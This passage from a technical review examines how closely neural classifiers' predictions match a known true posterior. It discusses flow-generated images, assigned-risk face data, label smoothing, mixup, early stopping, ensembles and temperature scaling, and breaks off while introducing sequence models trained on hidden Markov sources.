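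In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities themselves. They used TarFlow, a flow whose invertible function is built from transformers (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*). They trained a separate flow for each class of AFHQ, a collection of about 15,000 pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, and then generated 50,000 labelled pictures.

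The best possible accuracy on these pictures is 99.77%. After training on all 50,000, five types of network reached between 97.0% and 98.0%. The paper describes this as approaching the optimum, which is fair in percentage points, but the networks made nine to thirteen times as many errors as the best possible classifier.

Their main measure was the average KL divergence from Q to S. The first two columns below give their results for a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbouring regions) and a vision transformer, or ViT (which can relate distant parts of a picture from the first layer). The last two columns add the irreducible loss they report, 0.012 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

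| Training images | KL, ResNet-18 | KL, ViT | Implied log loss, ResNet-18 | Implied log loss, ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.131 | 0.172 | 0.143 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.141 | 0.102 | 0.153 |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.117 | 0.045 | 0.129 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.117 | 0.038 | 0.129 |

The ResNet's divergence fell by a factor of six, while the ViT's hardly improved. Khorasani and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of pretraining, since transformers usually need far more images to learn regularities that are built into a convolutional network.

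The ECE also fell as the training set grew, but at a different rate from the KL divergence. The paper takes this as confirmation that calibration and closeness to the posterior differ. That conclusion is right, but the rates would differ even without grouping loss. When errors in probability are small, halving them all halves the ECE but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter.

### Does the irreducible loss hide further learning?

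Khorasani and colleagues' figures for animal faces don't support their central claim that networks keep approaching the posterior after the total log loss has levelled off. They argue that this happens because the irreducible loss then dominates the total. But with 40,000 images, the KL divergence is still more than twice the irreducible loss for the ResNet and nearly ten times the irreducible loss for the ViT. Between 10,000 and 40,000 images, the ResNet's divergence falls by 21% and its implied total loss by 16%, so most of the improvement would have been visible in the total.

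The irreducible loss may be even smaller than 0.012. They also report that a picture carries 1.577 bits of information about its class. Three equally common classes have an entropy of 1.585 bits, so the remaining uncertainty is only 0.008 bits, or about 0.0055 nats. Whichever figure is right, a plateau in the total loss on this dataset must be mostly a plateau in the KL divergence.

The paper also states that the ResNet and the ViT reach similar total losses with many images and differ only in how they approach the optimum. But both networks face the same irreducible loss, so the difference between their total losses must equal the difference between their KL divergences, which is 0.091 at 40,000 images. A difference of that size would be detectable on an ordinary labelled test set.

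The claim probably doesn't hold on ImageNet-64 either, although that task is noisier. The dataset has small pictures in 1,000 classes, with an irreducible loss of 0.10 nats and a best possible accuracy of 96%. The largest training set had 45,000 images, or about 45 per class, so the remaining KL divergence was probably well above 0.10 nats.

The rates of improvement are also hard to reconcile. Khorasani and colleagues fit a power law in which the KL divergence is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of training images. For ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, they report an α of 0.039. At that rate, going from 100 to 40,000 images would lower the divergence by only 21%. A sixfold fall over the same range requires an α of about 0.30:

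α = ln(0.160/0.026) / ln(40,000/100) ≈ 0.30

The fitted exponents and the sixfold fall come from different networks, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be surprising if two such similar networks differed by a factor of eight. The ViT also doesn't appear to learn unusually slowly, judging by its α of 0.032, which is close to ResNet-50's and slightly above the 0.030 of two other networks. One of those two, ConvNeXt, has an α of 0.003 ± 0.003 on ImageNet-64, so its divergence there may not fall at all.

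It seems safest to treat the power law as unsettled and rely on the measured divergences, which improved greatly for one network and little for another. Even if ResNet-18 kept improving with an α of 0.30, it would need about half a million images to reach a KL divergence of 0.012.

### A nearly deterministic task

Animal faces are a poor test of moderate probabilities because the most likely class is almost certain for nearly all the pictures. The Bayes error is the average probability that the most likely class is wrong, and here it is 0.0023. At most 2.3% of the pictures can therefore have a true posterior of 0.9 or less for their most likely class, since otherwise the average would be higher.

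The KL divergence on such data mostly measures classification mistakes. When the true class is nearly certain and a network predicts another, it has given the true class a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 0.69 nats to the divergence for that image. After training on 50,000 images, ResNet-18's error rate was about 2 percentage points higher than the best possible classifier's. Those extra mistakes contribute about 0.014 nats or more to the average divergence, over half of the 0.026 measured with 40,000 images. A low divergence on such data is therefore weak evidence that the network would predict 0.7 where the true posterior is 0.7.

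Another experiment by Khorasani and colleagues shows that the moderate range has little effect on accuracy here. They trained a network on sets in which the three classes made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the pictures and tested it on balanced classes. Accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 97.4%. An imbalance of seven to one shifts the correct log-odds by 1.9. That would change many decisions on an ambiguous task, but it changes few when almost every picture has log-odds far from zero.

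The lack of ambiguity partly comes from the method. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. If each number adds an average of 0.005 nats to the log-odds of one class, the total is almost 1,000, and the posterior is indistinguishable from 1. This is probably why Khorasani and colleagues applied a "smoothing temperature" of 500 to the animal faces, which would reduce log-odds of 1,000 to 2 and the probability from almost 1 to 0.88.

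If they divided the log-likelihoods by 500 in this way, the result is a softened version of the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the flows. The classes that generated the pictures still follow the original posterior. A network that learned perfectly from those classes would therefore show some KL divergence from the softened version, so an unknown part of the measured divergence may not come from errors in the networks' predictions.

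They also trained networks on the posteriors instead of on single labels, which raised accuracy by up to about one percentage point in four of five training-set sizes. But the single labels were the most likely classes, not random draws from the posterior, so they did not reflect the uncertainty. The advantage might have been different with drawn labels. The networks trained on posteriors had an ECE of 0.018, which the paper calls near-perfect calibration. But on this task, a model that was always certain and right 98% of the time would have a similar ECE of 0.02.

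### Are generated images a fair test?

The main objection to these experiments is that the posterior is exact only for the generated images. Khorasani and colleagues concede that their flows define "a synthetic world, not nature", and that their findings apply to photographs only to the extent that the flows capture the relevant structure. The generated faces resemble the originals by several statistical measures but are visibly smoother, with 56 to 69% of the originals' fine texture variation. The authors reply that hidden progress and differences between architectures are "properties of the *models and metrics*, not the data source".

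That answer is reasonable for the claim that a network can fail to match a computable posterior, since one failure shows this wherever the images came from. But the size of the failure depends on how much the generated classes overlap, which depends on the generator.

Theisen and colleagues' results show that flows can make classes overlap too much. They calculated the Bayes error of flows fitted to eleven image collections and compared it with the best published error on the real images. For six of the eleven, the best published error was lower than the flow's Bayes error. The difference was largest for CIFAR-10, where the flow's Bayes error was 2.46% and the best classifier's error on the real images was 0.3%. They suspect that the flow had too few training images, and they call the lack of a clear way to check such estimates a major limitation of the method.

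Generators can also separate classes too much, as particle physicists found with jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, fitted generative models to different kinds of jet and trained classifiers on the generated jets. The classifiers fell far short of the best possible performance at distinguishing top-quark jets from ordinary ones, which suggested that much usable information remained unused.

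Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, tested that conclusion. The original approach uses a GPT-style model, which generates a jet one particle at a time. An improved model of this type gave an even larger gap. At the same rate of recognizing top jets, the computed optimum let through less than about a tenth as many ordinary jets as a leading classifier did. With a different type of generator, the gap was less than a factor of two.

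To find out which was right, Pang and colleagues used samples from the second generator as the real data and trained the GPT-style model on them. The true optimum was now known, and the GPT-style model's likelihoods implied a far better separation than that optimum. The model had introduced differences between the two kinds of jet that were absent from its training data and that the classifiers could not detect. They found signs that the model had overfitted.

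The question is not fully settled. Koller and Reyes-González (2026) applied the GPT-style approach to more kinds of jet in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, a follow-up with the same main title. The gap remained large for top quarks but nearly vanished in some other cases, and the training curves showed no conventional overfitting. They accept that the estimated limit can depend on the generator, so they compare kinds of jet instead of giving a value for the limit.

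The same thing could happen with the animal faces, where a separate flow for each class gives each class its own modelling errors. The exact posterior reflects any difference between these errors, even one unrelated to what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so they might explain some of the gap between 98% and 99.77%. Pang and colleagues' check would also apply here. It would involve generating pictures from one set of flows, training a second set on them, and testing whether the second set's likelihoods separate the classes better than the first set's.

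### Real faces with an assigned risk

In *Deep Probability Estimation*, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) assigned probabilities to real photographs from UTKFace, a collection of faces labeled with each person's age. A formula converts the age into a risk of an imaginary disease, and a random draw with that probability decides whether the person has it. The network receives only the photographs and the outcomes.

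They used five formulas, three of which imitate the spread of risks in a real application:

| Scenario | Risk at age 10 | At age 30 | At age 60 | Modelled on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | weather forecasts |
| Sigmoid | 0.009 | 0.56 | 0.9996 | |
| Skewed | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | vehicle collisions |
| Centered | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.55 | cancer survival |
| Discrete | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |

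Unlike the animal faces, this design provides moderate probabilities. Probabilities above 0.99 are common only in the Sigmoid scenario, where they occur for people aged 48 or older.

The assigned risk is not quite the true posterior, however. The outcome depends on age, and a photograph shows age only approximately. If a face could belong to someone of 30 or 50, the true posterior given the photograph is an average of the risks at those ages. The mean squared distance between a model's predictions and the assigned risks therefore has two parts:

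distance from assigned risk = distance from true posterior + average variance of the risk given the photograph

Even a perfect model would have a distance above zero, and its predictions would be less spread out than the assigned risks. As a practical reference point, Liu and colleagues trained a network on outcomes redrawn on every pass through the photographs, so that it could not memorize them. In the Linear scenario, this network's mean squared distance was 0.0114, so a typical error was about 0.11, equivalent to misjudging a person's age by 11 years. Nobody knows how much of this error a better network could avoid.

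### From early learning to memorized outcomes

With ordinary fixed outcomes, the predictions of the same type of network (a ResNet-18, trained on 16,641 photographs) at first moved towards the assigned risks and were fairly well calibrated. Later, the network memorized which people in the training set had the disease, and its predictions for new faces collapsed to nearly 0 or 1. In the Discrete scenario, none of these extreme predictions was justified, because the risks lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The predictions did not collapse when the outcomes were redrawn.

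Liu and colleagues proved that the same course of events can occur in logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, when the number of inputs is large and in a fixed proportion to the number of training cases. During the first steps of training, the mean squared distance from the true posterior falls. If there are too many inputs per training case, further training ends in a model that predicts only 0 and 1. The weights grow without limit, as they do in other linear classifiers trained on too few cases. (Experiments that train models for different lengths of time show how general a cause of overconfidence this is.)

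Early stopping, which keeps the version of the network with the lowest log loss on held-out cases, prevents the collapse but was not enough to make the probabilities accurate. In the Linear scenario, the early-stopped network had an ECE of 0.12 and a mean squared distance of 0.042. The scores that Liu and colleagues report for the different scenarios imply that the assigned risks have a variance of roughly 0.04 in this scenario. Always predicting the average risk, without using the photographs, would therefore have given about the same mean squared distance.

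They propose Calibrated Probability Estimation (CaPE), which continues training from the early-stopped network. It alternates between two targets, the usual outcome of 0 or 1 and the frequency of the disease among training cases with similar predictions. If the network predicts 0.6 for a person who has the disease, and half of the people with similar predictions have it, the second target is 0.5 instead of 1. The second target pulls the prediction towards the observed frequency, while the first continues to train the network to tell faces apart. The second target is useful only once the predictions carry information about the disease, and using it from the start of training gave worse results.

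The following table gives the mean squared distance from the assigned risk. Platt scaling recalibrates the early-stopped network, and the ensemble averages five networks.

| Scenario | Early stopping | Platt scaling | Ensemble | CaPE (smoothed frequencies) | Redrawn outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| Sigmoid | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
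| Centered | 0.0048 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Skewed | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 0.0055 | 0.0039 | 0.0022 |
| Discrete | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

The Linear results show both kinds of avoidable error. Recalibration, which can remove only miscalibration, lowered the distance from 0.042 to 0.025. CaPE and the ensemble lowered it further, so they must also have distinguished better between faces with different risks. In the Centered scenario, all the methods that used fixed outcomes stayed far from the reference network. Every risk there is fairly close to one half, so each outcome is almost a coin toss and reveals little about the underlying risk.

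CaPE had a clear advantage in the Linear scenario, a small one in most of the others and none in Skewed, where it tied with Platt scaling. Liu and colleagues also ran a version on CIFAR-10, assigning each of the ten kinds of object its own probability, from 0 to 0.9. It is usually clear what object a picture shows, so the assigned probability is much closer to the true posterior than it is with ages. CaPE modestly reduced the mean squared distance, from 0.030 to 0.025.

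### Which measures tracked the truth

Because Liu and colleagues knew the true risks, they could also check the measures that people use when the risks are unknown. They compared several of these measures with the mean squared distance from the assigned risk, across all the methods and scenarios. The Brier score, which is the squared error between prediction and outcome, followed this distance more consistently than the other measures, including the ECE.

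The Brier score works because its expected value is the mean squared distance from the assigned risk plus an amount that is the same for every model. In the Linear scenario, subtracting the distance from the Brier score leaves between 0.176 and 0.180 for all twelve methods. But the score ranks models reliably only when there are enough test cases. In the Centered scenario, the distances of most methods differ by less than 0.001, about the size of the statistical uncertainty in the Brier scores.

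Networks with similar ECEs could differ greatly in their distance from the assigned risks, and sometimes the closer network had the higher ECE. In the Linear scenario, the network with redrawn outcomes and the one with Platt scaling had almost the same ECE (0.041 and 0.043), but the one with Platt scaling was more than twice as far from the assigned risks. In the Sigmoid scenario, the network with redrawn outcomes was slightly closer to the risks than the one with Platt scaling, yet its ECE was nearly twice as high (0.064 against 0.035).

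Grouping loss explains some of this, and chance explains some of the rest. If the 2,329 test faces were divided into 15 equal bins, as in Liu and colleagues' tests on real data, each bin would hold about 155. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then have an ECE of nearly 0.03 in the Linear scenario, because the outcomes are random. Differences of 0.01 between good models therefore mean little on a test set of this size.

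## Experiments that smooth or overfit the model

Smoothing and overfitting can both leave a model with fewer extreme predictions than the true posterior. Smoothing pulls every prediction towards the middle, which makes the model underconfident unless it was overconfident to begin with. Overfitting usually makes the raw predictions on new cases too extreme, so the shortage of extreme predictions appears only after recalibration. By then the model is calibrated, so there is no underconfidence to correct.

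Most experiments with these methods use real data and report only ECE or log loss. So most of the comparisons with the true posterior below are calculations, many for the normal example with centres at 0 and 3.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the network's training targets. With K classes and a strength ε, the recorded class gets a target of 1 − ε + ε/K instead of 1, and every other class gets ε/K instead of 0. A typical strength is 0.1, the value used in the benchmark of *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation.

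The best possible prediction under these targets follows from the argument for ordinary cross-entropy. At an input where class k has true probability q_k, the average target for class k is

(1 − ε) × q_k + ε/K

The loss is linear in the target, so the expected loss is the cross-entropy against the average target, (1 − ε)Q + ε/K. This loss is lowest when the prediction equals that average. Replacing a random fraction ε of ordinary labels with classes drawn uniformly at random would give the same optimum.

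With two classes and ε = 0.1, the optimal prediction is 0.05 + 0.9Q, where Q is the true posterior, so it stays between 0.05 and 0.95. In the normal example, the true posterior is extreme for 49% of inputs, while the smoothed optimum is never extreme. Accuracy doesn't change, because the optimum is above one half exactly when Q is. The model is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.043. When it predicts 0.90, the outcome occurs 94.4% of the time. The grouping loss is zero because inputs with different posteriors still get different predictions.

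Anyone who knows ε can undo the smoothing by computing (S − ε/K)/(1 − ε). Temperature scaling can't undo it exactly, because it multiplies all log-odds by the same factor, and the factor needed varies with the posterior. A true posterior of 0.9 becomes 0.86, and restoring it requires multiplying the log-odds by 1.21. A posterior of 0.999 becomes 0.949, which requires a factor of 2.36.

Label relaxation, which *probly* also includes, limits predictions too, even though it imposes no penalty once the recorded class has a probability of at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, predictions of 0.9 and 0.99 both have zero loss when they are right, but 0.99 has a higher loss when it is wrong. With unlimited data and two classes, the best prediction therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.9 unless the posterior is exactly 0 or 1.

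These limits apply to the optimum, and a network trained on limited data may be far on the overconfident side of it. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned language models to follow instructions, with and without smoothing at 0.1. Fine-tuning on instructions had made such models overconfident. These are the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after training on one of their three instruction datasets:

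| Model | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothing | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and test. (Two of the models have identical results on one test, which looks like a copying error, but the pattern doesn't depend on those results.) An ECE as low as 0.012 suggests that the smoothing roughly cancelled the existing overconfidence, but it doesn't show that smoothing calibrates predictions in general.

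Huang and colleagues argue that smoothing only penalizes confidence, so it cannot help a model that is already underconfident. They expect this problem in small models with large vocabularies. If a language model has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a token whose logit is 10 higher than every other still gets a probability of only 0.08. It needs a lead of 15 to reach 0.93, and a small model may be unable to produce one. Consistent with this, the smallest two of three LLaMA3 models gained much less from smoothing than the largest. Gemma2-2B fits the argument less well, since it is small and has a vocabulary of that size, but was the most overconfident of the three models in the table. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap on Gemma2's logits, although a cap would normally limit confidence.

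A uniform ε also applies the same smoothing to every case. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) argue in *FedLAS* that this is a problem because a network in training can be overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others. Their method adjusts the smoothing for each case and can correct either error. They report a lower ECE than recent alternatives at the same accuracy.

### Mixup, weight decay and early stopping

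Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of random pairs of training cases. It uses the same random weight λ for the inputs and the labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 0.7 for "cat".

The best prediction for a blended input is the average target over all the pairs that could have produced it. In the normal example, an input of 3 could come from two class 2 cases, but also from a class 2 case above 3 blended with a little of a class 1 case. If λ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the best prediction is 0.92 at x = 3, where the true posterior is 0.989, and 0.97 at x = 4, where the true posterior is 0.9994. Unlike label smoothing, mixup puts no fixed limit on the predictions, but it makes the model underconfident in the same range.

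This calculation assumes that the network can't distinguish blended inputs from real ones. That is true when the input is a single number, but a blend of two photographs usually looks blended. A flexible network could learn to lower its confidence only on blends, so the effect on ordinary images may be much smaller.

Weight decay penalizes squared weights, and a strong penalty made logistic regression underconfident. In a deep ReLU network without constant terms or normalization, the effect compounds across layers, so shrinking the weights by 10% in each of ten layers shrinks the logits by 65%. Many networks also use batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers and cancels any change in the overall scale of the weights just before it. Weight decay then shrinks the logits mainly through the last layer, and in the other layers it changes what the network learns.

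Guo and colleagues varied weight decay in a 110-layer network with batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). As they increased the decay, the ECE kept falling well after accuracy had peaked, and rose only slightly at the strongest setting. The extra decay was evidently still removing overconfidence, because if the most accurate network had been calibrated, more decay would have made it underconfident and raised the ECE.

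Early stopping ends training before the logits grow large. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed how well this works when a model has more input features than training cases and the labels are noisy. They use "calibration error" for the mean squared distance from the true posterior, so their results concern how closely predictions match the posterior input by input.

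One paper proves that, for logistic regression whose form matches the data, the predictions approach the true posterior as the number of cases grows if training stops at the right moment. If training continues indefinitely, the log loss on new cases becomes infinite and the distance from the posterior stays above a positive constant. In a simulation with 2,000 inputs and 1,000 cases, the excess log loss and excess error rate were both small at a suitable stopping point and grew once the model fitted every training label. The proof uses the true weights to choose when to stop, and these are unknown in practice.

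Wu and colleagues also compared early stopping with weight decay. Stopping after t steps of size η gives weights similar to those from a penalty of strength 1/(ηt). The two sets of weights differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. These bounds are loose, but they explain why both methods can produce the same kind of underconfidence. A model that starts training from zero weights initially predicts one half for every input. In the normal example, stopping halfway to the correct weights would give the halved predictor, which makes extreme predictions for 5.9% of inputs.

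### Averaging several models

An average of calibrated predictors is usually underconfident, because each predictor is cautious about information that the others have. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two predictors that each say 0.25 or 0.75. All four combinations are equally common:

| Predictions | Average | Outcome frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
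| 0.25 and 0.75, in either order | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each predictor is calibrated on its own. For instance, when the first outputs 0.75, the second also outputs 0.75 half the time. The outcome occurs with frequency 1 in those cases and 0.5 in the others, which averages to 0.75. So when both output 0.75, the outcome is certain, but the average of their predictions is still 0.75.

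The general reason is a short calculation. For a calibrated predictor, the covariance between prediction and outcome equals the variance of the prediction. If we fit a straight line to the outcomes as a function of the average prediction, its slope is therefore

slope = (average variance of the individual predictors) / (variance of their average)

An average varies less than its members unless they all agree, so the slope is above one, as it is for an underconfident model in a reliability diagram. In the example, the variances are 0.0625 and 0.031, and the slope is two.

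Averaging can still be worthwhile. Each predictor in the example has a grouping loss of 0.0625 in squared error and no miscalibration. The average has a miscalibration of 0.031 and no grouping loss, so averaging halves the avoidable error. Recalibration would remove the rest.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found the same effect in a simulation with a known posterior. They fitted two logistic models, each using one of two inputs. Both models were nearly calibrated, but their average was clearly less so, and how much less depended on the correlation between the inputs. On the German credit data, averaging a logistic regression and a random forest made calibration no worse than the forest's, presumably because neither model was calibrated to begin with. Recalibrating that average raised its log loss from 0.52 to 0.75.

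The finite-data Bayes predictor is also an average, but it is exactly calibrated because its members are overconfident and averaging removes exactly that overconfidence. In the earlier example with ten cases per input and noise of 0.5, suppose we predict with one weight vector drawn at random from those that remain plausible after training. When it predicts 0.9, the outcome occurs only 82% of the time.

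An ensemble of neural networks lies between these cases. Its members are often overconfident, so averaging their predictions tends to help, but nothing ensures that they disagree by the right amount. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) points out that the disagreement depends on choices people usually make for other reasons, such as the batch size, the weight decay and whether every network sees the same data.

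One temperature for the whole ensemble may not be enough to correct this. In a simulated example from Heiss and colleagues, the ensemble is slightly underconfident where it has training data and overconfident outside that range. Dividing the log-odds by a number above one reduces the overconfidence but worsens the underconfidence. Their method therefore uses held-out data to fit two numbers, one that rescales each network's logits and one that stretches or shrinks the differences between the networks. The second matters most where the networks already disagree. On text classification tasks, this method lowered the log loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods, and all of that reduction is in the KL divergence from the true posterior.

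### How overfitting inflates the logits

A deep network that classifies every training case correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits, just as a linear classifier can. If the log-odds of the recorded class are 5 for every training case, the average loss is 0.0067. Doubling the logits reduces it to 0.00005 without changing any predicted class. If the average training loss is 0.001, the network assigns a probability of about 0.99 or more to at least 90% of the recorded labels.

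On the training cases, these predictions look calibrated because they are nearly certain and nearly always right. On new cases, the logits are almost as large, but more of the decisions are wrong. The face experiment is an extreme instance, in which the model memorized outcomes and its predictions collapsed to nearly 0 or 1. Unlimited growth of the logits harms even a model with a perfect decision boundary. In the normal example, such a model would end up with extreme predictions for all inputs instead of 49% of them, an infinite log loss, and a mean squared distance from the posterior of 0.0175.

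Guo and colleagues described this pattern in 2017. After they lowered the learning rate of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, its log loss on test images first dropped and then rose for the rest of training, while its test error improved from 29% to 27%. The network was getting better at choosing classes and worse at stating probabilities. Temperature scaling repaired most of the damage:

| Network | Images | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
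| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |

Later studies, which Berta and colleagues review, found that calibration varies widely with architecture and training method. The 2017 figures show how large overconfidence can be, but they aren't necessarily typical of networks today.

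### What recalibration leaves

Temperature scaling corrects the size of the logits but can't remove the noise that the network has learned. Suppose a classifier for the normal example also receives many irrelevant inputs and gives them some weight because of chance patterns in the training data. By Berta and colleagues' formulas, its expertise (set by the direction of the weight vector) then falls below 3. Temperature scaling lowers its confidence (set by the vector's length) to the same value, so the calibrated predictions vary less than the true posterior.

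The table below applies the formulas to three points in an imagined training run. The expertise and confidence values are illustrative but follow the usual pattern for images, where both rise and confidence rises faster. Losses are log losses, and the irreducible loss is 0.166.

| | Early | Middle | Late | True posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Confidence | 2.3 | 3.2 | 6 | 3 |
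| Error rate | 12.5% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0 |
| Total log loss | 0.291 | 0.259 | 0.321 | 0.166 |
| Extreme predictions, raw | 20% | 43% | 72% | 49% |
| Extreme predictions after temperature scaling | 20% | 28% | 32% | 49% |

The late model's raw predictions are extreme far too often. After temperature scaling, they are extreme for 32% of inputs, which is the correct share given what the model can distinguish.

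Before any correction, the middle model is overconfident but makes too few extreme predictions. This happens whenever a model's logits are too large for its expertise but too small to match the spread of the true posterior. For an expertise of 2.5, this occurs at confidences between 2.5 and about 3.6.

This range is wider for noise-free data, because the true posterior is always 0 or 1 and no model can make too many extreme predictions. A network that makes extreme predictions for 90% of cases, and gets 3% of those wrong, makes too few of them but is still overconfident in the ones it makes.

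Smoothing can also hide overfitting. Weight decay or label smoothing may keep the logits small while the network still fits chance patterns in the training sample. Averaging can do the same in a random forest. Each tree may fit its own training sample perfectly, but if 20 out of 100 trees disagree with the rest, the forest predicts 0.8. In these cases, the raw predictions can be more moderate than the true posterior, whether or not they are underconfident.

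### Calibration and refinement peak at different times

In the imagined run, miscalibration is lowest early in training, total log loss is lowest in the middle, and grouping loss is lowest late. Berta and colleagues found this order in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After each epoch (a pass through the training data), they fitted a temperature and recorded the remaining log loss as the refinement loss, which is the grouping loss plus the irreducible loss. They used the reduction in log loss as their estimate of the miscalibration. Their main illustration shows a larger effect than usual because they switched off weight decay to exaggerate it.

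The usual rule of stopping at the lowest log loss on held-out data therefore picks a compromise. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping at the lowest log loss after temperature scaling, and then applying the temperature. They tested this with weight decay switched on, training each network ten times for 300 epochs. All the losses below are on test images, after temperature scaling:

| Network and images | Stopped at lowest log loss | Stopped at lowest log loss after scaling |
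| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.120 | 0.119 |

Both columns have been recalibrated, so the differences between them come mostly from grouping loss. On CIFAR-100, the later stopping point lowered the loss by about 0.03 nats, even though the ResNet's accuracy was slightly lower (73.0% against 73.2%). Accuracy doesn't reflect this improvement because it measures only whether the most likely class is correct.

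The advantage is less dependable on small datasets. In tests on 196 tabular datasets, it became clear only above about 10,000 cases, which left 1,600 for choosing the stopping point. On average, log loss reached its minimum first, log loss after scaling reached its minimum later, and accuracy peaked late. Berta and colleagues also turned off label smoothing in one of the networks they tested, because smoothed targets move the minimum of the loss away from the true posterior.

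*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) followed networks on CIFAR-10 throughout training and found that calibration error closely tracked the sharpness of the loss, which is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. This suggests that one could influence calibration during training instead of only afterwards. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) handles refinement and calibration in separate stages. It first trains most of the network to place cases of the same class close together and cases of different classes far apart. It then freezes that part and trains only a final layer for classification and calibration.

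*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that improving accuracy can partly conflict with improving calibration when developers train language models by rewarding correct answers. If the model is overconfident and its confident answers tend to be the correct ones, a training step that raises accuracy also raises confidence, but better calibration would require lowering it.

The effects of each intervention on the three quantities are:

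| Intervention | Spread of raw predictions | Calibration | Grouping loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label smoothing | narrower, with a fixed limit | underconfident, unless it offsets overconfidence | zero at the optimum; can change either way with limited data |
| Mixup | narrower, without a fixed limit | underconfident, unless it offsets overconfidence | can change either way |
| Strong weight decay | narrower | moves towards underconfidence | falls if the decay suppresses noise, rises if it suppresses real patterns |
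| Early stopping | narrower than after full training | less overconfident; underconfident if very early | higher if useful learning was still to come, lower if only noise was |
| Averaging several models | narrower than the members' | underconfident if the members are calibrated, often better if they are overconfident | usually lower than a single member's |
| Training to near-zero loss | wider, often wider than the true posterior's | overconfident | often falls for a while, then can rise |
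| Temperature scaling of an overfitted model | narrower than before and than the true posterior's | close to calibrated | unchanged |

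## Sequence models on tasks with a known posterior

A language model is a classifier that makes a prediction at every position of a text. Its input is the preceding tokens, and its classes are the possible next tokens. Training uses softmax and cross-entropy, as for other classifiers, and a text of 1,000 tokens supplies 999 labelled cases. With unlimited data and perfect training, the model would therefore predict the true posterior, the probability of each next token given all the earlier ones.

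Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal posterior for human writing, so researchers train sequence models on the output of random sources whose rules they know. A common choice is a hidden Markov model. At each step, the source is in one of several hidden states, emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on that state, and then moves to a new state at random.

Suppose a source has two states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. If both states are equally likely at the start and the first symbol is a 1, Bayes' rule gives state A a probability of 0.8. After the possible change of state, this becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the second symbol is a 1 with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If the second symbol is a 1, the same steps give a probability of 0.701 that the third is also a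 1. This procedure, the forward algorithm, gives the exact posterior at every position of any sequence.

### Learning one source or inferring a new one

If the same source generates every training sequence, a network can store the source's probabilities in its weights. If the experimenter instead draws new probabilities for each sequence, the weights can store only what the sequences have in common, which is the family of sources and how often each member occurs. The network then has to infer the current probabilities from the part of the sequence it has already seen.

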